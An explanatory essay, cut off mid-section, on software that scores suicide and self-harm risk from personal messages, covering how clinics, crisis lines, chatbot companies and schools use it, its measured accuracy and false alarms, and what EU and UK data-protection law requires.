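# Regulating AI that assesses psychiatric risk from personal messages

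## What are risk tools, and who uses them?

A risk tool is software that estimates a person's psychiatric risk from what they write. Psychiatric risk is the chance that they will attempt suicide, harm themselves or become seriously mentally ill within a stated time. The writing may be a text to a clinic, a chat with a bot, a post on a social network or a message on a school account. The tool produces a risk score, which is a number or a category such as "low" or "urgent". When the score passes a set threshold, the tool issues an alert, which is either a notice to someone or an automatic response. The company that builds the tool is its developer, and the organisation that uses it on real people is its deployer. One developer may supply many deployers.

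Organisations mostly use risk tools because people write far more than staff can read. The US suicide-prevention lifeline answered only about 30% of incoming chats and 56% of texts in 2020, according to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023). Where staff take messages in order of arrival, an urgent one can wait behind dozens of routine ones. Chatbots have added to the volume. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates, using figures from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with the chatbot.

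Clinicians assessed this kind of risk long before software did, and they find it difficult. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) describes clinical assessment as a judgment based on a person's words, circumstances and, above all, history, since past suicide attempts and self-harm are the most reliable signs of later risk. Most AI systems have no access to that history. People also move towards and away from crisis, sometimes within one conversation, and clinicians disagree about how appropriate it is to label anyone "high risk" or "low risk".

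### One message, step by step

Swaminathan and colleagues built a tool for a US telehealth provider with more than 200,000 patients. It is a good example because their account covers the whole process, from a patient's message to a specialist's response.

The software first collects the messages that patients send their clinicians through the provider's chat system, along with the time of each message and the patient's identifier. In October 2022 it collected 102,471 messages from 32,803 patients. These patients were writing to a health service and could expect someone there to read their messages. Other deployers collect text that people wrote for friends, a teacher or a machine.

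The software then scores the message in two passes. First, a filter checks it against a list of crisis terms that experts compiled by hand, and a message with none of the terms counts as no crisis. In that month the filter set aside 92,676 messages, about nine in ten, including a few real crises whose wording was not on the list, such as "tired of being alive". The remaining 9,795 messages went to a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. This classifier used logistic regression, an old and simple method that gives each feature of the text a weight, adds the weights up to a total z, and converts the total into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). It had learned its weights from 721 older messages, about a third of them real crises. "Crisis" included domestic violence and thoughts of killing someone else as well as suicide and self-harm, so the score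 covered more than psychiatric risk.

Clinicians and data scientists together set the alert threshold at 0.01, so an estimated 1% chance that a message indicated a crisis was enough to trigger an alert. A threshold that low makes sense if missing a crisis is much worse than reading a harmless message, but it meant that staff read many harmless messages.

The alert was a post to the crisis team in Slack, a workplace chat program, showing the patient's message and a link to their medical record. A crisis specialist then read the message, marked whether the software had flagged it appropriately, and took over. This is human review, in which a qualified person examines the risk score before anyone acts on it. Staff also kept reading the unflagged messages as part of their ordinary work.

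Before the tool arrived, the average wait from message to specialist was more than nine hours. With the tool, the median wait on a typical day was between 8 and 13 minutes. The figures are not quite comparable, because a few very slow replies can raise an average without changing the median, but the wait did fall from hours to minutes. Swaminathan and colleagues left the question of whether patients fared better as a result to future work.

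### How software arrives at a score

Early tools were little more than word lists. When the US charity Crisis Text Line opened in 2013, its staff picked 50 words by instinct, and any conversation that opened with one of them moved ahead in the queue. According to Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, the system flagged the message "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" because it contained "suicidal".

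Classifiers improved on this by weighing many weak signals together. Facebook (2018) described a system that split each post into chunks of text and gave a positive weight to chunks that appeared more often in suicidal posts than in others. A separate classifier did the same for the comments, since friends who write "Are you OK?" have often noticed a real problem. Another program combined these scores with facts such as the hour and the day of the week. Facebook trained the system on posts that friends and family had reported and its reviewers' decisions about them. The score therefore measured how closely a new post resembled posts that had worried people before, which is useful but falls short of forecasting what the writer will do.

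Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, don't need such word weights. A deployer can instruct one in ordinary English to rate a conversation, and the model can take context into account. The amount of text being assessed has also grown. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about worrying passages so that ChatGPT can use them in a later, separate chat. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, but they bring the system closer to assessing a person than a single message.

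Risk tools still need a threshold. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underrated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. Changing a threshold can change who receives an alert, even if the model stays the same.

### Who deploys risk tools

Clinics are the most familiar setting for risk tools. Talkspace is a US company that offers therapy online and by text. According to its *AI supports high-quality, human-first care*, its software scans members' messages for signs of self-harm risk and sends an urgent alert to their therapist, who already knows them.

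Crisis lines use scores to decide whom to answer first. Nancy Lublin, who founded Crisis Text Line, told Tri States Public Radio (2020) that an algorithm ranks texters by severity before a volunteer counsellor with about 30 hours of training takes the conversation. One evening in December 2017, when a viral Instagram post brought record numbers of texters, the algorithm moved a person at high risk to the top of the queue and a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, according to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*. The counsellor then assesses the risk by asking about thoughts of suicide, plans, means and timing, and if the answers are alarming, brings in a supervisor, who may call the emergency services. Since the score sets only a texter's place in the queue, a score that is too low delays the reply, which could be serious on a busy night.

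Social networks score what people write to each other. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, software finds and ranks worrying posts, and trained staff then decide whether to offer support resources or contact the emergency services, according to Meta's *Suicide prevention*. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) reports more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in the previous year.

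Chatbot companies differ most in whom they alert. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, alerts only the user. It says a small AI model scans active conversations and displays a banner with helplines. The banner can also appear for a novelist whose plot involves suicide or, Anthropic says, for someone asking how to help a friend, so it isn't a definite sign of the user's own state.

OpenAI also offers adults an opt-in feature, announced in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), that lets them name a friend or relative as a contact. If the monitoring software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. A small trained team then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief notice without any of the chat's content. A weakness is that nobody is notified unless the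 user has set up the feature, and NPR found that a new user could create an account without seeing any mention of it.

Meta now alerts parents who use Instagram's supervision tools when their teenager's chat with its assistant, Meta AI, suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. Staff review every flagged chat first, and they alert the parent even if the teenager's intent is unclear. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about adults' and teenagers' conversations with Meta AI. That would be a change from early 2026, the period reflected in Saltz and Leibowicz's survey of the leading chatbots, in which they knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or to its own human helpers.

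Pupils have the least choice about whether these tools scan their writing, because they are mostly children and often need a school account to do their homework. Gaggle, a US company, sells school districts software that scans what pupils write in these accounts. Its own reviewers look at flagged items, and the company then notifies school officials.

### Judging a person and talking to them

A therapist assesses a patient's state and talks with the patient to improve it. Software can do one without the other, as with Talkspace's alert system, which only assesses patients while the human therapist talks with them. Laws treat the two activities differently. Some restrict software that acts as a therapist, while others require chatbot companies to detect users who may be suicidal.

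Many products both talk with users and assess their risk. In June 2026, Talkspace launched Tee, a chatbot for adults that costs $19.99 a month (Talkspace, 2026). Tee talks through stress, relationships and anxiety, remembers past conversations, and identifies possible suicide risk, violence, abuse and seven other kinds of risk. Licensed clinicians oversee it. Woebot, an earlier mental health chatbot, also ran a detector for "concerning language". But its founder, Alison Darcy, recalls in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that Woebot kept telling people it was not a crisis service and that no human was reading along.

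General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. Anthropic trains Claude to respond to distress with care, runs a separate detection system, and states that Claude is not for diagnosis or therapy. Facebook's explanation of its classifier has carried a similar disclaimer since 2021. These disclaimers matter legally because medical-device law depends on a product's intended use, meaning what its maker says it is for through claims, labelling and design. But many people use chatbots as therapists regardless of the terms of service.

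One answer is to regulate the task rather than the technology. Daniel Barron, another contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume, argues that safety only has meaning for a specific job, and that regulating "AI" as a single category makes as little sense as regulating "drugs" that way. This seems right but incomplete. A product like Tee does several jobs within one conversation, and the consequences of even a single job, such as scoring messages for suicide risk, depend on who does it and why.

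### One model, three deployers

Suppose that one developer sells one model, and three organisations deploy it:

- **A, the clinic.** Patients agree to share their messages. The model scores them and alerts the clinic's staff.
- **B, the chatbot company.** The model scores users' chats. A high score makes the details of a crisis line appear on the user's screen.
- **C, the school.** The model scores pupils' messages on school accounts and alerts a member of staff.

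If someone types "I can't do this any more" at a clinic, on a chatbot or at a school, the same model gives the message the same score. At the clinic, a nurse opens the patient's record and phones them. On the chatbot, no human reads the message, and the user sees a phone number that they may ignore. At the school, a staff member learns something about a child's state of mind, or perhaps only about a maths assignment, and the child may not have known that anyone was looking. Different laws apply to the software in each setting.

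### Statutes, guidance and standards

The rules for A, B and C also differ in force. A statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, binds everyone it covers, and courts or regulators can penalise those who break it. Rules that an agency makes under a statute bind in the same way. In the European Union, a regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive takes effect through each state's own legislation.

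Guidance is an agency's published account of how it reads the law and plans to enforce it. It does not bind the courts, and a company may depart from it if it can comply with the law another way, though few want to test this. An agency can usually revise guidance much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

A technical standard is a detailed specification from an expert body. For example, the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 13485 covers quality management at medical device makers. Following a standard is voluntary unless a statute, a regulator or a customer's contract requires it.

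## How accurately can software judge risk from messages?

Software has become fairly good at spotting messages that mention suicide or self-harm. It is much worse at identifying which writers are in danger, and there is little evidence that it can predict from messages alone who will attempt suicide. A developer can therefore report high accuracy for a risk tool without showing that it predicts suicide attempts.

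### Counting the mistakes

A risk tool can miss a person who is at risk or flag a person who isn't. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it doesn't flag. Lowering the alert threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so a developer can usually improve one by making the other worse.

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that concern people who are actually at risk. It depends on both the tool and the base rate, which is how common risk is among the people whose messages the tool scans.

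Suppose that a tool has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity and scans the messages of 100,000 people, of whom 500 will attempt suicide in the period that the score covers. The tool flags 80% of the 500, which is 400 people. It also flags 10% of the other 99,500, which is 9,950 people. Only 400 of the 10,350 alerts are right, or about 4%. Now suppose that the same tool scans 100,000 clinic patients, of whom 10% are at risk:

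| | General users | Clinic patients |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People at risk | 500 | 10,000 |
| Rightly flagged | 400 | 8,000 |
| Missed | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,950 | 9,000 |
| Positive predictive value | 4% | 47% |

Alerts at the clinic are correct far more often because twenty times as many people there are at risk, while the number of people wrongly flagged hardly changes.

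If s is sensitivity, c is specificity and b is the base rate, the positive predictive value is sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)). The likelihood ratio, s / (1 − c), is quicker to use and gives the factor by which an alert multiplies the odds that someone is at risk. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, it is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. An alert therefore raises the odds from 1:199 to 8:199 among general users, and from 1:9 to 8:9 at the clinic.

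Even if only 4% of alerts are correct, a person flagged is about eight times as likely to be at risk as the average user. That might justify showing them a helpline number, but hardly sending the police.

This is a problem for any rule that ignores the setting. If a regulator required 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the same model would pass at the clinic, the chatbot company and the school. Yet nearly half of the clinic's alerts would be correct, compared with 1 in 25 of the school's if its pupils resembled the general users in the table. A minimum positive predictive value could stop the chatbot company from showing a helpline banner, even though a mistaken banner does little harm. A sensible rule would require the developer to report how the model performs, and the deployer to report how common risk is among its users and what happens after an alert.

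### What researchers have counted as "risk"

Psychiatric risk is the chance of future harm, but researchers seldom follow people long enough to see who attempts suicide. Most instead test whether software can reproduce a questionnaire answer or a rater's label. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), researchers have done little to establish whether language models' assessments predict later outcomes, and they rarely test the models at thresholds that would matter in a clinic.

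In an early attempt to judge risk from phone messages, Cook, Progovac and colleagues (*Novel Use of Natural Language Processing (NLP) to Predict Suicidal Ideation*, 2016) studied 1,453 adults in Madrid who had survived a suicide attempt and recently left emergency or psychiatric care. Participants answered questions on their phones, including an open one, "how are you feeling today?" The researchers counted people as at risk if they reported, at any point in the study, that they had felt no will to live. Software that read only the open answers had a sensitivity of 56%, a specificity of 57% and a positive predictive value of 61%. A simple model that used ordinary questions about things like sleep, appetite and anger did better, at 76%, 62% and 73%.

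The software was right 61% of the time, but about 57% of the participants had reported the feeling, so flagging everyone would have been almost as accurate. The words the software weighted most heavily included the Spanish for "restrooms" and "we work", which suggests that it had partly learned chance patterns in the sample.

In *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts*, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2020) analysed 83,292 Facebook posts by 1,002 US adults recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They defined risk by participants' results on the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard questionnaire about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen person at risk above a randomly chosen person who isn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect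 ranking gives 1. A model that predicted risk directly from the posts reached 0.62 to 0.63. A model that also learned to predict personality, loneliness, depression and anxiety reached 0.70 to 0.75.

AUC measures how well a model ranks people by risk. It doesn't depend on the base rate, so a deployer can't use it alone to work out how many alerts will be right. In this sample, 36% of people met the study's criterion for general risk, far more than a company scanning all its users should expect.

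Researchers studying crisis chats have used the counsellor's own judgment as the label. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on 5,992 chats from SafeUT, a text-based crisis service in the western United States. Counsellors had rated about 15% of the chats above "low risk". The model flagged 62% of these and correctly left 93% of the others unflagged. Of the chats it flagged, 60% had been rated above "low risk".

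Four reviewers then reread the chats on which the model and the counsellor disagreed. The model had rated the risk lower than the counsellor in 32 of them, and the reviewers agreed with the model in 15 of those. Of the 33 chats that counted as false alarms, 20 contained some discussion of suicidality. Counsellors handle several conversations at once and may record risk badly, but they can also see a person's earlier contacts with the service, which the model couldn't. It is hard to measure a tool's accuracy against ratings that are themselves doubtful.

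Results like these encouraged optimism. *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* (Arowosegbe and Oyelade, 2023) reviewed 20 studies and concluded that text analysis could provide cheap and effective alternatives to labour-intensive prevention. But some of the studies were small and artificially balanced. One compared 37 suicidal emergency patients with 33 others, and another compared 30 suicidal teenagers with 30 matched controls. In a sample where half the people are suicidal, the tool from the table above would have a positive predictive value of 89%.

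### Predicting later harm

The strongest evidence about prediction comes from medical records and official registries rather than messages. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. They excluded studies that relied on self-reports.

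Across all outcomes and study designs, sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, specificity from 91% to 95%, and positive predictive value from 6% to 17%. The 82% came from studies of self-harm that compared selected cases with selected controls, a design that tends to overstate accuracy. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms identified 45% of suicides and 46% of self-harm cases, and classed the rest as low risk. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. They concluded that the algorithms were no better than older risk questionnaires, and not accurate enough for screening or for choosing whom to treat.

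The likelihood ratios in their analysis ran from 6.5 to 9.9, so the 8 in the worked example is realistic. Using a ratio of 10, they calculated the share of alerts that would be right over a year. It would be 0.1% for suicide in the general population, 17% for suicide among people who had left hospital after treatment for self-harm, and 66% for repeated self-harm in that same group.

Even the 66% is too high for most purposes, because it covers a whole year. A clinician or crisis counsellor usually wants to know about the next few days, and fewer people come to harm in a shorter period. About 6.5% of people harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks.

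Research on teenagers shows a similar gap between ranking people well and finding those at risk. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, a 2025 meta-analysis, reports a good pooled AUC of 0.84 for suicide attempts. But for self-injury without suicidal intent, the models together identified only 51% of the teenagers who hurt themselves (sensitivity), while correctly ruling out 96% of those who did not (specificity).

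Software might judge risk better from messages than from hospital records, because records change slowly and a person's texts can change within hours. *In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in five adolescents who were admitted to hospital in a suicidal crisis during a six-month study. An app had recorded what they typed on their phones, about 21,000 entries each. Software measured how often they used suicide-related language and how often their messages were negative in tone.

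In four of the five people, both measures rose above the person's own average in the ten days before admission. Suicide-related language rose most in the last five days, and in one case it was 11 times the usual level on the day before. But both measures also rose at times when no crisis followed, so an alert based on them would sometimes have been wrong. Two clinicians who read the messages noticed personal conflicts and trouble at school that the software missed, mostly because it could not follow the conversation around each message.

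The data suit this question because they link private messages to a dated event, but five cases are far too few to estimate sensitivity or specificity. All five teenagers also had a history of suicidal crises, so the pattern may not hold before a person's first crisis.

### What language models have changed

Results from large language models depend heavily on the model, the instructions and the task. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (2025), Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues tested Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from 2023, on 100 transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis chat service for young people. Four trained raters had scored each transcript on a 16-item suicide-risk scale, and the researchers chose 25 transcripts at each of four risk levels.

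The model did little better than chance at recognising moderate risk. At the "very high" level its best sensitivity was 31%, with a specificity of 92%. Its output was also contradictory, in one case stating that a patient had confirmed a suicide plan and then that there was no current suicidal ideation. The human raters agreed closely about which cases were low risk but only weakly about which were high risk, so their high-risk ratings were an uncertain standard for testing any model. Still, software can compare well with professionals on some tasks. Thomas and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4, a stronger model, detected 62% of suicide plans and clinicians detected 53%, though clinicians were right more often when they identified a plan (70% against 60%).

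The instructions that a model receives seem to matter at least as much as its size. Many companies rely on moderation filters, which software vendors built to detect content that breaks a platform's rules. In September 2026 Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, compared OpenAI's filter with language models that had received a psychiatrist's written definitions. The test set was 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. The psychiatrist had placed each post at one of four levels:

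- a mention of suicide with no sign that the writer is at risk
- passive thoughts of death, or marked distress
- active suicidal thoughts with signs of moving towards action
- a past or imminent attempt, or another acute crisis

The researchers used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1. Averaged over the four levels, the filter scored 0.395 at best, and the best language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.562. Random guessing would have scored 0.24. The filter often overestimated severity, placing 69 of the 123 third-level posts and 21 of the 54 second-level posts in the most severe category. Larger and newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, did worse than Haiku with the same instructions.

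On the coarser task of separating the two lower levels from the two higher ones, the filter had an F1 score of 0.86. Calling every post high risk would have scored 0.79, because about 65% of the posts belonged to the higher levels. On a second set of 405 short sentences written by a clinician, many of them unrelated to suicide, the filter's score on the same task fell to 0.40–0.43, below the 0.50 it would have scored by flagging every sentence.

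I would not read the 0.562 as a measure of how well a model detects danger.

One psychiatrist defined the levels, labelled all 516 posts and wrote the instructions for the models, so a high score partly reflects agreement with that person. Two other psychiatrists checked 20 of the posts, and their labels were always within one level of the original. Krishnan and colleagues say their labels do not measure suicide risk, since nobody knows what happened to the people who wrote the posts.

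Everyday messages are harder to judge than posts on a crisis forum, because hardly any of them concern suicide. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026), trained staff labeled 171,468 entries that 22 teenagers had typed on their phones. Only 749 entries, or 0.44%, concerned suicide. A word list that the researchers had adapted to teenage slang found 86% of these, and 57% of the entries it flagged were about suicide. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, also found 86%, but only 36% of the entries it flagged were about suicide.

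Many entries that did mention suicide were no cause for alarm. In a larger group of teenagers, the word list flagged 8,247 entries, and staff judged 53% of them to be about suicide. Of those about suicide, an estimated 14.5% expressed the writer's own genuine, current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and about 20% were jokes or exaggeration, such as "missed the bus kms", where "kms" stands for "kill myself". Therefore, only about 8% of all flagged entries expressed the kind of danger an alert is supposed to catch.

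GPT-4o mini was poor at picking out the genuine entries, with a sensitivity of 65% and a positive predictive value of 34%. Using it as a second step after a word list still helped. Compared with other teenagers, those with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour had 1.3 times the odds that the word list would flag an entry, and 2.7 times the odds that both the list and the model would. Bloom and colleagues did not train the model for the task, and newer models may do better.

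Counting messages instead of people can also hide how many false alarms a tool produces. The word list wrongly flagged only about 0.3% of the unrelated entries, but the teenagers in the hospital study typed at least 75 entries a day on average. If 1,000 pupils typed that much, the same error rate would produce more than 200 false alarms a day. Pupils probably type less on school accounts than on their phones, but a school has to plan for the total number of false alarms.

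The most encouraging recent result comes from *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. A language model read each conversation four times and flagged it if at least three readings found possible suicide risk or self-harm. Clinicians who didn't know the results reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations and found such content in six. The model had flagged all six and five others in the sample, for a specificity of 99.2% and a positive predictive value of 55%.

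With only six cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Ash's separate safety classifier was less reliable. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations that it had missed, though the chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The study suggests that a good language model can find talk of suicide even where it is rare, but it has no data on whether the users later came to harm.

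### Errors across languages and groups

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups, most obviously between speakers of different languages, and the evidence on language is thin. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) compares a model trained on Arabic transcripts with one trained on English machine translations of the same calls. The English model found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls and raised 6 false alarms among the other 42. The Arabic model found 12 and raised 3 false alarms. This doesn't establish that translating first is safer, because the difference could be chance. With only 18 high-risk calls, a single call changes the share found by more than five percentage points.

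Direct comparisons between dialects are hard to find, though one study of depression compared Black and White Americans' Facebook posts. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, reproduces its main results. A model trained on White users' language produced scores that correlated with depression at 0.39 for White users and 0.13 for Black users, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for Black users was still 0.13 when the model was trained on Black users' language, so more varied training data may not be enough. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the result may arise because people who expect prejudice have good reason to keep distress out of public posts. If so, the gap might be smaller in private messages, but that needs testing.

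Bloom and colleagues' word list performed worse in a group aged 8 to 16 with less severe problems, where its F1 score fell from 0.68 to 0.40. Only 0.06% of this group's entries concerned suicide, and the lower base rate probably explains much of the drop. Among the older, higher-risk teenagers, the list flagged more entries from girls, White teenagers, and sexual and gender minorities. The researchers could not tell whether these groups wrote about suicide more often or whether the list was biased.

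Some people also write in ways that no general test will cover. One Ash user had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger, and the safety classifier did not react when the user later wrote only in that code. Teenagers change their slang and sometimes disguise words because they know software is monitoring their messages, so a tool can become less accurate over time even if its software stays the same.

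### What a false alarm costs

False alarms burden different people from those the tool helps, and the burden depends on the response. A chatbot user may see an unwanted banner, a clinic's patient may get a worrying phone call, and a pupil may have to discuss a joke or a private matter with a teacher and perhaps with parents.

Stronger responses can do more damage. Krishnan and colleagues warn of involuntary psychiatric evaluations, unwanted calls to emergency contacts and the loss of a place where someone felt safe to talk, any of which can discourage a person from seeking help again. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms also become less attentive and more likely to miss a real one. Spittal and colleagues argue that if a service reserves its most intensive care for people whom an algorithm flags, most of that care will go to the wrong people.

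The extra workload from false positives is well documented for clinical risk questionnaires. Claims about how message-scanning software affects the people it wrongly flags are mostly reasoned predictions so far, and researchers need to measure these effects. The predictions are plausible, especially for young people. Bloom and colleagues point out that writing about suicide is often a way to express distress or support a friend, and that monitoring may stigmatise it. Teenagers who learn that an ordinary message can lead an adult to check on them may say less or move to unmonitored platforms, and the tool would then miss more of the people it was meant to find.

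## What does European and UK data-protection law require before messages are read?

In the EU and the UK, a deployer needs legal grounds before a risk tool reads anyone's messages. A clinic can usually find them easily, but a chatbot company will struggle to find grounds that cover all its users. Whether a school has grounds depends mostly on whether its country has passed a suitable law.

The main statute is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which the UK kept in amended form after leaving the EU. It covers every "processing" of personal data, which includes a program scanning a message and deleting it a second later, even if no human sees it. Companies outside the EU must also comply if they offer services to people there. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

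Most duties fall on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to use the data. The clinic, the chatbot company and the school are each the controller of their own scanning. A developer that only runs the model on their instructions is a "processor", which has fewer duties and a contract that limits what it may do. If the developer also uses the messages to improve its own model, it becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own permission.

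### Is a message health data?

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of certain sensitive data, including health data, unless an exception applies. "I have depression" is clearly health data, but "I can't do this any more" is less clear because it may be about an exam.

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has read the ban broadly. *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but the Court held that the ban covers it because readers can usually work out the official's sexual orientation from the name. As Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* explains, the ban extends to any data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information".

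The Court went further in case C-21/23 (2024), about a pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon. The judges disagreed with the Court's adviser, the Advocate General, who thought that an order revealed little about the buyer's health because people also buy medicine for others. According to Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision*, they held that information can count as health data whether or not it is accurate and whether or not the controller meant to obtain sensitive data.

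Most of the people a psychiatric risk tool flags may not be at risk, but a "high risk" score is still health data about each of them. A "low risk" score probably is too, since it also describes someone's mental state.

It is less clear whether the ban covers the raw messages. If any remark that might hint at someone's health counted, almost all private correspondence would be health data, and the Court has not said how remote a hint can be and still count. But in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), it held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. A deployer that scans messages for signs of mental illness would be unwise to argue that they contain no health data, and it is safer to treat the whole stream as health data from the start.

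### Finding two permissions

A controller needs one of the legal bases listed in Article 6 to process any personal data. If the data are sensitive, it also needs one of the exceptions listed in Article 9.

Article 6 is the easier of the two to satisfy. A private clinic can rely on its contract with the patient, and a public hospital on its public task. The chatbot company can ask for consent or rely on "legitimate interests", which means showing that the scanning is necessary and that users' interests, especially children's, do not outweigh the company's. A state school can't use legitimate interests for its official work, so it needs a public task based on a law that is itself proportionate. Panopticon's *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022) notes that the Lithuanian case also concerned proportionality, and the Court found that putting partners' names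 online went further than fighting corruption strictly required.

Article 9 causes more trouble. Four of its exceptions could apply to a risk tool:

| Exception | A, the clinic | B, the chatbot company | C, the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Usable, but seldom needed | Best option for adults | Weak |
| Health care | Strong | Weak for a general chatbot | Weak outside a school health service |
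| Vital interests | Emergencies only | Emergencies only | Emergencies only |
| Public interest, under a specific law | Seldom needed | Depends on the country | Best option where such a law exists |

**Explicit consent** means that a person, after receiving clear information, expressly agrees to a stated purpose and can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. It suits optional features, such as OpenAI's Trusted Contact, much better than universal scanning. Consent may not be free if the chatbot company makes scanning a condition of using the product, but if people can refuse, some of those most at risk probably will. Where an online service relies on consent, a parent must give it for a child below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16, yet a teenager may be writing to a chatbot because they can't talk to their parents.

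Consent is an especially weak legal basis in schools because pupils cannot easily refuse the people who grade them. In 2019 the Swedish data-protection authority fined a school board 200,000 kronor (about €19,000) for taking attendance with facial recognition. The families had agreed to it, but the authority found the consent invalid because the pupils depended on the school. The same reasoning would apply to scanning pupils' messages.

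**Health care** is the natural exception for the clinic. It covers prevention, diagnosis and treatment by or under the responsibility of someone bound by professional secrecy, and it does not require the patient's consent. Sorting messages so that a nurse sees the urgent ones first fits this exception well, but selling the scores to an advertiser would fall outside it.

A general chatbot company can hardly claim the exception for diagnosis and therapy after stating that its product is for neither. Talkspace would have a better argument for its chatbot Tee, which licensed clinicians oversee, if it offered Tee in Europe.

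The **vital interests** exception is of limited use for preventing suicide because, for sensitive data, it applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Someone typing to a chatbot usually can consent, even in distress. In the *Meta* case, which concerned the equivalent basis in Article 6, the Court held that a commercial social network could not use the protection of life to justify processing in an abstract and preventive way. The exception might therefore allow a company to give an ambulance service the details of one person who has stopped responding, but it would not allow the company to scan a million people's messages to find that person.

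The **substantial public interest** exception applies only if EU or national law provides for the processing and sets safeguards. A school in a country without such a law has no clear exception to rely on. In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 lets an organisation process health data without consent to protect a child, or an adult at risk, from harm if asking for consent would be unreasonable or would undermine the protection. The processing must be necessary, and the organisation must usually have a written policy on it.

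### Why Facebook left out the EU

None of these permissions was available for Facebook's suicide detection. It scanned posts by people who had never explicitly agreed to it, Facebook was not their health provider, and the scanning was preventive. In November 2017, the company announced that it would extend the software to most of the world, but not the EU.

Three years later it introduced a limited version in Europe. The software could now find posts that probably broke Facebook's and Instagram's rules on suicide and self-harm, make them less visible, and remove the clearest cases. It still did not send European posts to human reviewers who could put people in touch with local organisations or the emergency services. Instagram said this was because regulators might see such a review as a mental health assessment.

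Human review is the usual safeguard against a bad score, but Facebook held it back because a reviewer who assesses whether someone is in danger is making a judgment about that person's health. Software that only checks whether a post breaks the rules looks more like ordinary moderation. Under the Court's later rulings, that distinction would offer little protection, because it doesn't matter whether the controller intends to learn about someone's health.

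Critics can fairly say that the GDPR kept a potentially life-saving service from Europeans, but Facebook could have asked users for explicit consent and chose not to offer the full service on that basis. How much Europeans lost also depends on how well the software worked.

### When a score counts as a decision

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), Article 22 restricts a decision about a person only if automated processing alone produces it and it has legal or similarly significant effects on that person.

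A risk score can count as a decision even when someone else chooses what to do about it. The CJEU found this for a credit score in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A bank refused a woman credit after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had worked the score out. SCHUFA gave her only a general outline and said that the rest was a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision, but the Court rejected that argument.

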